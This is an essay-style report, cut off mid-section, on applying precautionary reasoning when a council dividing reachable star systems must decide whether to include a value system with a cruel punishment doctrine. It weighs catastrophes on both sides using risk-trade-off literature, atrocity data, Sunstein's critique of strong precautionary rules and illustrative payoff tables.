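# Precaution when both excluding and including a value system could be catastrophic

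## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

Precaution means acting against a possible grave harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Governments practise it with new chemicals and medicines, under rules known collectively as the precautionary principle. These rules are easiest to follow when only one option is dangerous. They are harder to follow when acting might cause one catastrophe and holding back might cause another. Deciding which value systems should get a share of the long-term future's resources is one such case. Including a value system may supply the resources for cruelty on a vast scale, while excluding it may start a war or destroy something valuable, so precaution counts against both choices.

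In a hypothetical case, a council representing all of humanity is drafting a treaty to divide the star systems that people will be able to reach. A tenth of the people hold a value system, V, and have asked for a tenth of the resources. V has an old liturgy, a large body of music and poetry, and a tradition of caring for the sick that outsiders admire. It also has a doctrine that serious wrongdoers must suffer for a very long time, as an end in itself rather than as a deterrent. National laws on Earth have mostly prevented V's holders from carrying out this doctrine, but they could do so in star systems of their own. The council can refuse V any share, grant the full tenth, or grant a much smaller share.

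### Why the ruling may last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a division of star systems could last far longer than treaties on Earth, which lapse or get amended. The main reason is defence-dominance, which means that territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. If this is true of star systems, whoever receives one at the start can keep it indefinitely. Owners might sell some or give them away, but the first allocation would still heavily shape the last one. Governments could also write a treaty into the aims of the AI systems that run their police and armies, store copies of the original system in several places, and use those copies to check whether its successors had drifted. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he is confident that it is likely enough to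 deserve work now.

A ruling is "locked in" if there was real uncertainty before it about how some feature of society would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. MacAskill borrows this sense of the term from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A locked-in ruling can still be reversible, since a later council might be able to reopen V's case but never do so.

Distance adds to the difficulty, because news of wrongdoing in another galaxy may take millions of years to arrive, and by then outsiders may be unable to stop it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every departing spacecraft carry a superintelligent monitor with the power to enforce a short universal code, which would forbid, among other things, creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The paper acknowledges that this would also be a lock-in event. A code that is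 too strict and too hard to amend could prevent moral progress, and rogue groups would find their way around one that is too loose. With a monitor, part of the council's problem would become how to word the code, which is hard to get right. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, has a supplement on governing space. As quoted in a reader's comment on *AI 2040*, the supplement concedes that even advanced AI might need a good deal of reflection to define the exact bounds of torture and slavery.

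Permanence is still partly a choice. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a forum post from July 2026, suggests allocating the first thousand light-years now and leaving each further shell of space to a later competition or civic process, so that people can correct mistakes between rounds. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* likewise recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Staging is less help in correcting mistakes about what the council has already handed over. A group that was left out can apply again in the next round if it still exists, but star systems that V's holders have settled and can defend would be very hard to take back. The example assumes the difficult case, in which the ruling lasts.

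### How the council may be wrong

The council is uncertain about some facts about the future, such as whether a tenth of humanity would accept a refusal or fight, and whether V's holders would honour a ban on the worst punishments once they were light-years away. Much apparent moral disagreement comes from different answers to factual questions like these. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill mention two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. Better forecasts could end that disagreement, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI would be good at providing them. They do not think it would bring everyone to one moral view, because people who start from different intuitions, and reflect on them in different ways, can reach very different conclusions without making any factual mistakes.

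The council may also misjudge V because doctrines change, sometimes quickly. Plural marriage was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US federal government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, so anyone who had judged the Church's future members by its 1880 doctrine would have been wrong. V's holders might likewise abandon its punishments. But the Mormons were pressured by a government that had power over them, and V's holders would face no such pressure in star systems that nobody can conquer. Their views might even harden. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to edit their own convictions, so that a zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt and to design children who share the parents' beliefs. A doctrine that most of V's holders now read figuratively could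 in this way end up being carried on by the few who mean it literally.

Finally, the council's own morality may be mistaken. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, observes that most people since the rise of agriculture have lived among grave wrongs, including cruel punishment, often without noticing them. That history counts against V, but it should also lower the council's confidence in itself, because whichever values had won out over the past few centuries, the people who grew up with them would have called the result progress. The council's horror at V's doctrine may be entirely justified, but the horror isn't proof that it is. The council also can't choose a division of space that everyone finds harmless if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right to expect that any allocation would count as a catastrophe on some moral view.

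### The terms

A *value system* is a set of ultimate aims that a group holds, which determines what the group thinks resources are for. Nearly everyone, including V's holders, wants health and wealth, but largely as means to their ultimate aims, since both help with almost any aim. Agreement on such things is therefore little evidence of what people would do once they had plenty of them, and the council is dividing enough resources that they would have plenty.

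*Exclusion* means giving a value system no share of future resources, and *inclusion* means giving it some share, however small. Neither term describes how the people who hold those values are treated. The council is deciding whether any star systems go to V's aims, and V's holders keep their homes and legal rights on Earth either way.

Decision theorists speak of *risk* when someone knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as an insurer does with house fires. They speak of *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, when someone knows the outcomes but not their probabilities. The council can say that exclusion might lead to war, but it has no set of similar cases from which to estimate how often it would. In intermediate cases, the council could defend a rough range, such as 5 to 40 percent, but nothing more precise. Which of these situations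 the council is in may affect how it should choose, because a rule that averages over outcomes requires probabilities.

*Moral uncertainty* is different, and better forecasting doesn't remove it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she doesn't know what she ought to do with it because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The council would be in Alice's position if it had a perfect history of the next billion years under each possible treaty. Its members would know exactly how much music V's holders would write and how many people they would punish, but they could still disagree about which history was better.

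Value systems also differ in how many resources it takes to satisfy them. *Linear value* rises in proportion to the resources devoted to it, so ten times as many star systems, used equally well, are ten times as good. Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, is the usual example, and it is extremely demanding. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that, on this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve roughly one 20-billionth of the available value. Linear aims can also be selfish, such as wanting to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to oneself.

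*Easily satisfied value* is value that can be almost fully achieved with a small amount of resources. For example, a person's ideal might be a hundred billion free and happy people living in peace around one star. If the council raised that person's share of the cosmos from 1 percent to 10 percent, it would add almost nothing by their own standards, while the same increase would multiply the value of a linear aim by ten.

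Fewer moral views may be easy to satisfy than one would guess. *No Easy Eutopia* considers views on which good things count only up to a ceiling, and good and bad things are tallied separately. Suppose that a single happy solar system already gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and that bad things weigh as much as good ones. Then a civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars falls below half of the best achievable value if one star's worth of its resources goes to something bad. Such a view requires little good, but its limit on bad things is almost impossible to meet. A single value system can also combine easy and hard demands. V's holders might need only one world for their temples but believe that every wrongdoer under their rule must be punished in full, so their prisons would grow with their territory.

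A *suffering-focused view* is a moral view that gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness or other goods. People who hold one can still value happiness but think that no ordinary amount of it makes up for torture, or that the value of good things is limited while the badness of suffering is not. On some of these views, widespread settlement of space is a moral catastrophe however the council divides it, because more inhabited worlds mean more places where terrible suffering could occur.

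### Three options and two theories

The same table applies to every rule the council might try. It compares the three options under two moral theories. One values flourishing, meaning rich and varied lives and the cultures that sustain them, and the other is suffering-focused.

| Option | V's share of resources | Theory that prizes flourishing | Suffering-focused theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude V | 0 percent | 20 | -50 |
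| Small share | 1 percent | 60 | -60 |
| Full share | 10 percent | 100 | -100 |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and someone who thinks V's punishments are worse could replace -100 with -1,000. They let anyone check by arithmetic what a given rule recommends and see how the recommendation changes when a number does. Zero stands, by convention, for a cosmos that nobody ever settles. To keep moral uncertainty separate from factual uncertainty, as MacAskill and his co-authors generally do, the table also makes the simplifying assumption that the council knows what each option would bring.

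On the theory that values flourishing, exclusion is worth 20 because most of humanity still spreads through space, but a long war over the refusal ruins much of what it builds, and V's culture dies out. The small share is worth 60 because it averts the war and V's culture survives, though on too few worlds to develop fully. In the outcome worth 100, V's culture has room to develop fully alongside the others.

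Every option is bad under the suffering-focused theory. Exclusion scores -50, which covers the suffering expected wherever people live and the suffering from the war. The small share avoids the war but lets V's courts begin their work, so it scores slightly worse, at -60. The full share scores -100 because it puts the doctrine into force across a tenth of the settled cosmos.

Neither column changes in proportion to V's share. If flourishing rose in a straight line from 20 to 100, it would be 28 at the 1 percent share. The table has 60 because avoiding a war and keeping a culture alive take little territory, so the first 1 percent brings half the gain. In the suffering-focused column, the first 1 percent brings only a fifth of the added harm, and the rest comes as the punishments spread.

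Within each column, the sizes of the gaps matter as well as the order of the numbers. On the flourishing theory, the step from exclusion to a small share matters exactly as much as the step from a small share to a full one, since each is 40 units. MacAskill and colleagues call this kind of scale an interval scale, and degrees of temperature are another example. Doubling every figure in the column and adding ten, which gives 50, 130 and 210, would still describe the same theory. For now, we also assume that a unit in one column is worth the same as a unit in the other, though that needs its own argument.

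The next steps are to list the catastrophes on each side, determine whether a precautionary rule favors either side, and set the baseline for measuring losses and gains. The report then applies two rules to the table: maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available outcome is smallest. It then covers tiny probabilities of vast suffering, rivals who exaggerate the danger of each other's values, and dividing the resources as a hedge.

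## Listing the catastrophes on each side

The council's figures, such as the 20 units of flourishing that remain after exclusion and a war, represent particular events, and someone has to work out what those events might be. The council can start with V's doctrine of punishment, the danger that caused the dispute, but it also needs to study the war that might follow an attempt to prevent V's prisons.

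Regulators make this mistake with ordinary hazards. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener collected case studies from health and environmental policy in which a measure against one danger created another. They call the danger that a measure aims to reduce the *target risk*, and a danger that it creates or worsens a *countervailing risk*. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020), Wiener argues that the case for precaution is strongest for extreme risks, which might end civilisation, but that the precautions may themselves cause a catastrophe. He calls these cases "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs". The council faces one whichever way it rules, so it needs to list the catastrophes that each ruling could cause.

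### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks into four classes, according to whether the new danger is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The environmental lawyer Daniel Esty summarises these classes in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), a review of their book.

Airbags show why the second question matters. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites American figures that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. This is a *risk offset*, because the deaths caused are of the same kind and in the same group as the deaths prevented, so they simply reduce the benefit. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. If the people saved were mostly adults, this is a *risk transfer*, in which one group bears a danger so that another can escape it.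 Both kinds of airbag saved more people than they killed, but a parent might reasonably object to the passenger-side ones.

In the other two classes, the type of harm changes. Putting less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer but exposes the same people to more waterborne disease, which is a *risk substitution*. Removing asbestos from a building protects its occupants from cancer but may injure the workers who remove it, which is a *risk transformation* because both the harm and the victims are different.

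The council can sort its dangers in the same way. The target risk is cruel punishment when it considers excluding V, and war when it considers including V.

| Class | A danger of excluding V | A danger of including V |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (same harm, same people) | V's leaders on Earth, embittered by the refusal, secretly punish the dissenters whom the council hoped to protect | V spends its new wealth on weapons and attacks the groups that gave it a share to avoid a war |
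| Substitution (different harm, same people) | Dissenters within V escape its prisons but die in a war over the refusal | V's members escape a war but come under courts that no outsider can restrain |
| Transfer (same harm, different people) | The council's police torture people whom they suspect of secretly holding V's beliefs | The council's members live in peace, but V makes war on a weaker neighbour |
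| Transformation (different harm, different people) | V's dissenters are safe, but everyone else lives under a permanent security state | People alive today avoid a war, and V punishes people who have not yet been born |

Sorting these possibilities doesn't make any of them likely. The offset under exclusion is probably the smallest, because national laws still limit what V's leaders can do on Earth. The transformation under inclusion could be the largest, and the people who would suffer from it have no vote on the treaty.

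### Dangers of inclusion

The case against giving some groups a share rests mainly on what similar groups have done with power before. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 report, makes this case at length. It defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. It lists fanaticism in this sense as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, among them the Taiping Rebellion in China, the Holocaust, and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo.

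The count includes 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million of these, or 68 percent. A separate analysis of events with more than 500,000 deaths attributes 69 percent of the deaths to fanatical actors and 16 percent to actors who were clearly not fanatical. Democracies account for less than 3 percent.

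These results depend on what counts as an atrocity. The authors counted only intentional mass killing. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse, but left out the famines in British India (25 to 30 million deaths) and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million) because they regard those deaths as unintended. For three nineteenth-century atrocities with poor records, they also counted deaths from disease and starvation. They split the Second World War into three entries, though they point out that fanaticism would still account for most of the deaths if the war were a single entry. Adjusting for world population would probably have put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and reduced the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven.

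They leave out unintended deaths because intentional killing reveals what people ultimately want. As technology improves, fewer people die from famine and disease that nobody wanted, so a larger share of the remaining harm will be deliberate. Counting this way makes sense for predicting what a group would do with a galaxy. It is less helpful for predicting what indifferent people would do, and their indifference can also kill millions.

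The count has a more basic limitation for the council's purposes. It measures how many atrocities had fanatics behind them, whereas the council needs to know how likely a given value system is to lead to an atrocity. These probabilities can be very different. The same report estimates that between 500 million and 1 billion people hold fanatical views today, using support for ideological violence as a rough proxy, and hardly any of them will ever take part in a massacre. It identifies only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2 percent of the world's population.

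V may not be fanatical. Its doctrine of punishment is cruel, but its holders have applied to a council for a tenth of the resources, which people who regard all compromise as betrayal don't usually do. The record of fanatical movements therefore gives the council more reason to look closely at V than to expect the worst from it.

Some readers of the report objected that confident liberal ideologies have also caused deaths on a large scale. They cited Indonesia, where a purge of communists in 1965 and 1966 killed between 500,000 and 1 million people with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments, and the British Empire, where officials used classical liberal ideas to justify doing little about major famines. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism drove the Indonesian killings, and that Western governments hid their part in them because it violated liberal principles. Liberal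 states also have courts, elections and a free press that can expose such crimes and sometimes stop them, while one-party states have usually abolished these checks. David Althaus, who answered some of the comments, agreed that liberals should not be complacent about their own capacity for error.

The point about self-correction is good, and the council should prefer value systems whose holders can find out that they were wrong. But if the rest of the reply is right, and a massacre that liberal governments supported counts as the work of fanatics, then the tally no longer shows which value systems are safe. It shows that a certain state of mind is dangerous, and liberals can fall into it too, as can a council that has become certain that V is evil.

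The fanaticism report argues that fanatics who controlled even 1 percent of the accessible universe in the far future could cause astronomical suffering. The council therefore may not be able to draw reassurance about the small share from the fanatical regimes of today, which control so little of the world that the harm they can do is limited. With 10²² stars within reach, 1 percent is 10²⁰. If V's holders built a prison for a million people at only one in every billion of those stars, they would hold 10¹⁷ prisoners, more than ten million times the number of people alive today.

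Outsiders might not be able to intervene, or might not care enough to try. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, yet its ability to do enormous damage to any attacker has helped protect it from intervention, despite its prison camps. Territory in space may be even easier to defend. All of this assumes that the group would want to build the prisons and would keep wanting to. The argument shows that a small share isn't safe merely because it is small, but not how likely the cruelty is.

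The report's survey of whether anyone wants such things covered 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The analysis included only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said that they had answered honestly, and met a few other conditions. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement that if hell did not exist, or had ceased to exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Two similar statements concerned a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.

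Because people agree to all sorts of things in surveys, the study also used a stricter combined measure. It counted only participants who scored at least 5 out of 7 on the statement about hell, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and answered a separate question by saying that at least 1 percent of all people deserve this. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14 percent of participants met all three conditions, compared with 19–25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Figures for the other two statements were similar but mostly slightly lower.

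The paper advises caution about these results. The questions were abstract, and people who rush through online surveys for money may have read them as asking whether evil is bad. The samples did not represent national populations, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. Many participants also contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, the researchers excluded 87 percent of the sample. Of the remaining participants, 51 percent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25 percent also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 percent met the third condition as well. The American and British participants were recruited through a different company from the others, so the differences between countries may partly reflect who signs up for which website.

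These figures make it hard to dismiss the preference as one that nobody has, but they shouldn't be read as the proportion of people who would build a hell. According to the report, no serious theologian is known to have recommended building one, and most believers would think it blasphemous for humans to take over God's judgment. The report also warns that advanced AI could one day make carrying out such a wish as easy as ticking a box, so a careless answer would no longer be harmless.

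The survey's participants were ordinary people in six countries, and none of them belonged to a sect like V. If even a few percent of the people in every group would punish wrongdoers forever, the council could refuse V and still hand star systems to thousands of people who share its worst belief. Part of the danger listed under including V therefore belongs under excluding it as well.

### Dangers of exclusion

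After setting out the dangers of fanaticism, the same report cautions against concluding that fanatics must be disempowered "at all cost", because "such absolutism would itself risk conflict". The report makes this point only briefly, but it is the basis for the whole second column, which lists the catastrophes that exclusion could cause.

War is the first entry. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, which he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it expected him to use any concession to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. The political scientist James Fearon, whose account the report quotes, thinks both sides clearly wanted to avoid this war, and that Stalin's inability to make a believable promise may have helped to cause it. The Finns had good reason to fear what he would do with the islands,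 but refusing him still led to war. The same could happen to the council if it refuses V because it doesn't trust V's promises.

Exclusion may also remove a reason for restraint. V's holders would have much less to lose from a rebellion if they had no star systems than if they had even 1 percent of them. The report describes how people who believe that others have violated something sacred can come to feel that things cannot get any worse, and will then fight whatever their chances. A share would not guarantee peace with such people. The Islamic State went to war in 2014 with perhaps $2 billion a year, against a coalition backed by a country that spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces. But V's holders are a tenth of humanity, and presumably only some of them are that reckless, so refusing V a share might persuade the rest to join the fight.

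The council could also destroy something valuable without noticing. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that a majority will ban what a minority values most. The majority may act without malice, simply finding the practice repellent or pointless, and if the minority was right about its value, nobody else will feel the loss. Outsiders already admire V's music and care for the sick, so any decent list will include these. But V's holders may care most about the liturgy, which outsiders may regard as a curiosity. The figures for flourishing reflect what the council can appreciate, so exclusion might destroy more value than they indicate.

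Nazi Germany lost more than it expected when it drove out its Jewish scientists. Many of them fled to the democracies and helped to defeat it. The regime also disparaged relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and the fanaticism report partly attributes the failure of the German nuclear programme to this. Persecuting people for their ancestry is different from, and worse than, refusing resources to a set of aims, but the example shows how a regime can discard something of great value because of who produced it. Germany's rivals made its mistake obvious within about a decade. If the council made a similar mistake about V for the whole of reachable space, there might be no rival left to reveal it.

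People have often condemned movements that later generations came to admire. The report cites Martin Luther King Jr. as someone with strong moral convictions who was not a fanatic, since he was open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. That judgment is easy to make now, but in the 1960s the FBI wiretapped King as a suspected threat to national security. A council that relied on the FBI's files would have put the civil rights movement on the wrong list. Authorities have also condemned many movements that deserved it. The council should therefore ask what evidence a condemnation is based on, and whether the people making it would have noticed if they were wrong.

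Finally, someone has to enforce an exclusion, and the power to enforce it may be more dangerous than the excluded group. The Indonesian purge, which readers raised against the fanaticism report, is a well-documented case. In 1965, the Indonesian Communist Party was legal and had about three million members, more than any other communist party outside China and the Soviet Union. On the night of 30 September, a group of military officers began a series of kidnappings and killed six generals. The army, under Major General Suharto, blamed the whole party. Over the following months, soldiers and civilian militias killed party members, trade unionists, peasants and people who had merely been denounced by their neighbours. American officials gave the army lists of communists' names.

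Suharto then used the emergency to take over from President Sukarno. He banned the party and the spreading of its doctrines, and ruled until 1998. The authorities held hundreds of thousands of people for years without trial, then kept former prisoners, and often their relatives, out of many jobs for decades. In the documentary *The Act of Killing*, made more than forty years later, some of the killers cheerfully re-enact their murders.

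The army's supporters had some reason to fear communism. Stalin's and Mao's governments are both among the worst killers in the fanaticism report's count, and nobody can know what Indonesian communists would have done with power. But that danger was speculative, whereas the purge actually killed people, most of whom had nothing to do with the generals' murders. Listing only the crimes of communism would have made the purge look like a precaution.

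V's holders would be much better off than Indonesia's communists, because the treaty would leave them their homes and legal rights, but those protections would be hard to maintain. Beliefs are not visible from outside, so to be sure that no star system ever goes to V's aims, the council would need to find out who secretly holds V. Settlers could leave Earth under another name and revive the doctrine later. Each such case would be an argument for more surveillance and fewer rights, and the council could end up excluding V's holders from society as well as keeping star systems from V's aims.

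### How a list can mislead

A list that covers both sides can still be badly lopsided, often because it includes only what is easy to picture. Esty notes that the Exxon Valdez oil spill provoked far more public anger than the burning of coal, although coal's damage to the air is well documented. Similarly, the horrors of V's prisons are easy to imagine, but nobody can picture the music that V's composers would have written on worlds they never reached. Counting deaths does not solve the problem, because it leaves out the suffering of the living. North Korea's government has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, too few to rank among the ten worst atrocities, but most of the country's 26 million inhabitants live in misery.

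People listing the catastrophes may also be tempted to include only harm that others do. The fanaticism report describes factory farming as arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, but leaves it out of its count for practical and methodological reasons. Factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, and the people who pay for it are mostly not fanatics. If the council excludes V, other groups will get V's tenth, and what they do with it is a consequence of exclusion. Some of them might farm animals on every planet they settle. The people writing the list may find this hard to see because they eat meat themselves.

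Harm to people who take no part in the decision is similarly easy to leave out. Graham and Wiener call such people an "omitted voice". Esty describes how a well-organised community that campaigns against a waste incinerator may succeed only in moving it to a place with less political influence. The council's omitted voices include V's future prisoners, who belong in the column for including V, and future children who would have loved growing up in V's culture, who belong in the column for excluding it.

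The worst mistake is to list catastrophes on only one side. As Esty points out, people who refuse to compare risks still trade one against another, but they do it implicitly, and public fear or lobbying may decide the result. A council that lists only V's possible crimes is in effect assuming that excluding V would do no harm, and a council that lists only the dangers of war is assuming the same about including it.

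The two columns need not be equally long. Wiener concedes in the 1998 article that some claims about countervailing risks are exaggerated, and shows how this can happen with asbestos. Workers who remove it risk injury, but they would face some risk in other jobs too, so only the difference counts against removal. Likewise, V's holders would commit some cruelty and suffer some losses under any treaty, so the list should record only the cruelty and losses that a ruling adds.

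The council also cannot follow every consequence to its end. In the 2020 article, Wiener advises judging whether looking into a further side effect would improve the decision enough to justify the cost and delay. It is worth a great deal of work to learn whether V's holders would really go to war over a refusal, because the answer could change the council's ruling. The council need not investigate whether the war would also damage the trade in Martian ceramics, since the answer could not change the ruling.

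Specialists disagree about who should do this work. Esty favours a small, central group of experts with enough authority to resist lobbying, while Graham and Wiener are wary of making anyone a "physician king" and would rather teach decision-makers at every level to look at the whole problem. Esty's solution has an obvious weakness for the council, because accident experts can be fairly neutral about airbags but nobody is neutral about what the universe is for. V's holders should at least help to write the column on exclusion, since they know best what they would lose and how angry they would be. But both they and the neighbours who fear them have strong reasons to exaggerate, so the council would have to check what each group tells it.

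## Checking whether a precautionary rule gives any direction

With catastrophes listed on both sides, the council might look to the precautionary principle to decide which side to guard against. Versions of the principle appear in many international agreements, but they differ a good deal, and some could not help the council at all.

### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under this principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

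The usual example of a strong form is the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if cause and effect aren't fully established. The damage doesn't have to be serious or irreversible, and the precautions don't have to be cost-effective. The burden of proof shifts to whoever proposes the activity, who must show that it is safe. The full text, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces, also calls for a democratic process and for considering every alternative, including doing nothing.

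Nobody has proved that V's holders would build prisons in space, or that they would fight if the council refused them. Under a rule like Rio's, the council couldn't use that lack of proof as a reason to ignore either danger, but it would still have to choose a treaty. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people can comply with the Rio wording without taking any precautions, as long as they don't give uncertainty as their reason.

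Weak forms still have some use, because some people reject even those. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel treats the weak form as a constraint on how people decide, which rules out any method that leaves them unable to act whenever evidence is incomplete. For example, a council that insisted on a full cost-benefit analysis might wait forever for a reliable probability of war. The constraint would require the council to use a different method, but wouldn't determine which treaty it should choose.

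### How a strong rule can forbid everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), accepts the weak forms and rejects the strong ones. He defines a strong rule as one that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk must have some scientific plausibility, but not much. If we limit the rule to grave harm, which makes it easier to defend, his argument runs as follows:

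1. A strong precautionary rule forbids any step that carries a plausible risk of grave harm.
2. Every available step carries such a risk, and so does doing nothing.
3. Therefore, the rule forbids every available step, and it forbids doing nothing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the rule has to reject one of them. The second premise is a factual claim that may be true of one decision and false of another.

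Sunstein thinks this was true of arsenic. In 2001, the US government was deciding whether to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Estimates of the lives that the stricter limit would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year. Keeping the old limit might therefore kill more than a hundred people a year, so a strong precautionary rule forbids it.

But the stricter limit might also kill people. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that in parts of the West and Midwest, where natural arsenic can exceed 700 parts per billion, the cost of removing it had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers dug wells and ended up with worse water. The expense itself could also cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. One estimate is that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost leads to a death, and another is that it takes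 $15 million. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year, which implies about 28 deaths a year on the first estimate and 13 on the second. Researchers dispute these figures and Sunstein doesn't endorse them, but a strong rule applies to any plausible risk, so it forbids the stricter limit too. A compromise of 20 parts per billion would carry some of both dangers.

Because 112 deaths is more than 28, a regulator comparing the worst cases would still have some reason to prefer the stricter limit, at least until someone estimated the deaths from private wells. A strong rule can't use that reason, because both risks are large enough to trigger it and it has no further step for comparing them.

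The council is in the same position. A strong precautionary rule forbids excluding V, because that may start a war. It also forbids giving V the full tenth, which may supply the resources for V's prisons. The rule forbids the small share too, since even 1 percent of the reachable stars leaves room for cruelty on a vast scale. It also forbids postponing the treaty, which might set off a race to occupy whatever territory each group can defend. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, says that such a rule "condemns the very steps that it requires".

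Wingspread's burden of proof doesn't break the tie, because both sides are proposing something. V's holders can't prove that their descendants will be merciful. The council would be proposing to keep a tenth of humanity from pursuing its aims in space, by force if necessary, and it can't prove that this is safe either.

### Why the rule seems to help

Even if strong rules forbid everything, many people find them useful. Sunstein argues that this is because people notice only some of the risks, and he draws on psychology for five reasons why.

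One is *loss aversion*, people's tendency to dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. In the classic experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more than people who had not. With new technologies, people may likewise worry about the harm they could suffer and overlook the benefits they could miss. For the council, which option feels safe depends largely on who seems to own the stars already. If nobody seems to, V's prisons look like a new harm and its unwritten music looks like only a missed gain, so exclusion feels safe. If V's holders seem to have a claim to their tenth, refusing it feels like taking something away, so inclusion feels safe.

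People also tend to believe that nature is benevolent and that danger comes from interfering with it. In one survey, though, 85 percent of toxicologists rejected the statement that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. Council members could likewise judge what counts as interference by what they imagine would happen if everyone left things alone. Someone who imagines untouched stars will see V's settlements as the interference, while someone who imagines each people going its own way will see the ban that way.

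The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people lists of well-known men and women. When the men on a list were more famous, people thought it contained more men, and the same happened with women. Sunstein suggests that the heuristic partly explains why Americans came to fear nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island, while the French, who relied on it heavily without a serious accident, did not. The council would probably think it prudent to exclude V if it met soon after a religious massacre, and to give V a share if it met soon after a world war.

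Strong emotions can lead to *probability neglect*, in which people give too little weight to how likely an outcome is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid some chance of a $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. When the threat was a short, painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Members who keep imagining endless torture might therefore demand almost the same precautions against a remote chance of it as against a near certainty. Members who keep imagining burning cities might react the same way, but the precaution they would want is to give V its share.

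The last reason, *system neglect*, is a failure to see how one change affects everything else. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region, where they could drill wells, immunise children or take better care of the cattle. Many of them, including highly educated people, caused disasters because they dealt with one problem at a time. They increased the herds, for instance, without foreseeing that the cattle would overgraze the land. The council could make the same mistake whether it includes or excludes V. If it gives V a share out of fear, other groups may learn that they can gain influence by threatening war. If it excludes V, other groups with unpopular doctrines may arm themselves before the council acts against them. Dörner's successful participants tended either to take small, reversible steps or to see the full set of effects at once, but the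 council can't take many reversible steps if its ruling will last.

These experiments are good evidence of how people think about mugs, shocks and simulated cattle, but they didn't test people applying a precautionary rule, so the link to the rule's popularity is Sunstein's hypothesis. A biased person can also still be right, and Sunstein thinks the facts seem to justify strict controls on greenhouse gases. But since each of the five biases can favour either ruling on V, the council shouldn't put much trust in a feeling that one ruling is obviously more cautious.

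### When a bare possibility is enough

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a related objection in 2002. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he found that every version of the principle has three parts: a *damage condition*, which specifies the kind of harm; a *knowledge condition*, which specifies how much evidence is needed; and a *remedy*. In the version he calls the *catastrophe principle*, the harm is a catastrophe, and the knowledge condition is met if, for all anyone knows, the catastrophe might happen.

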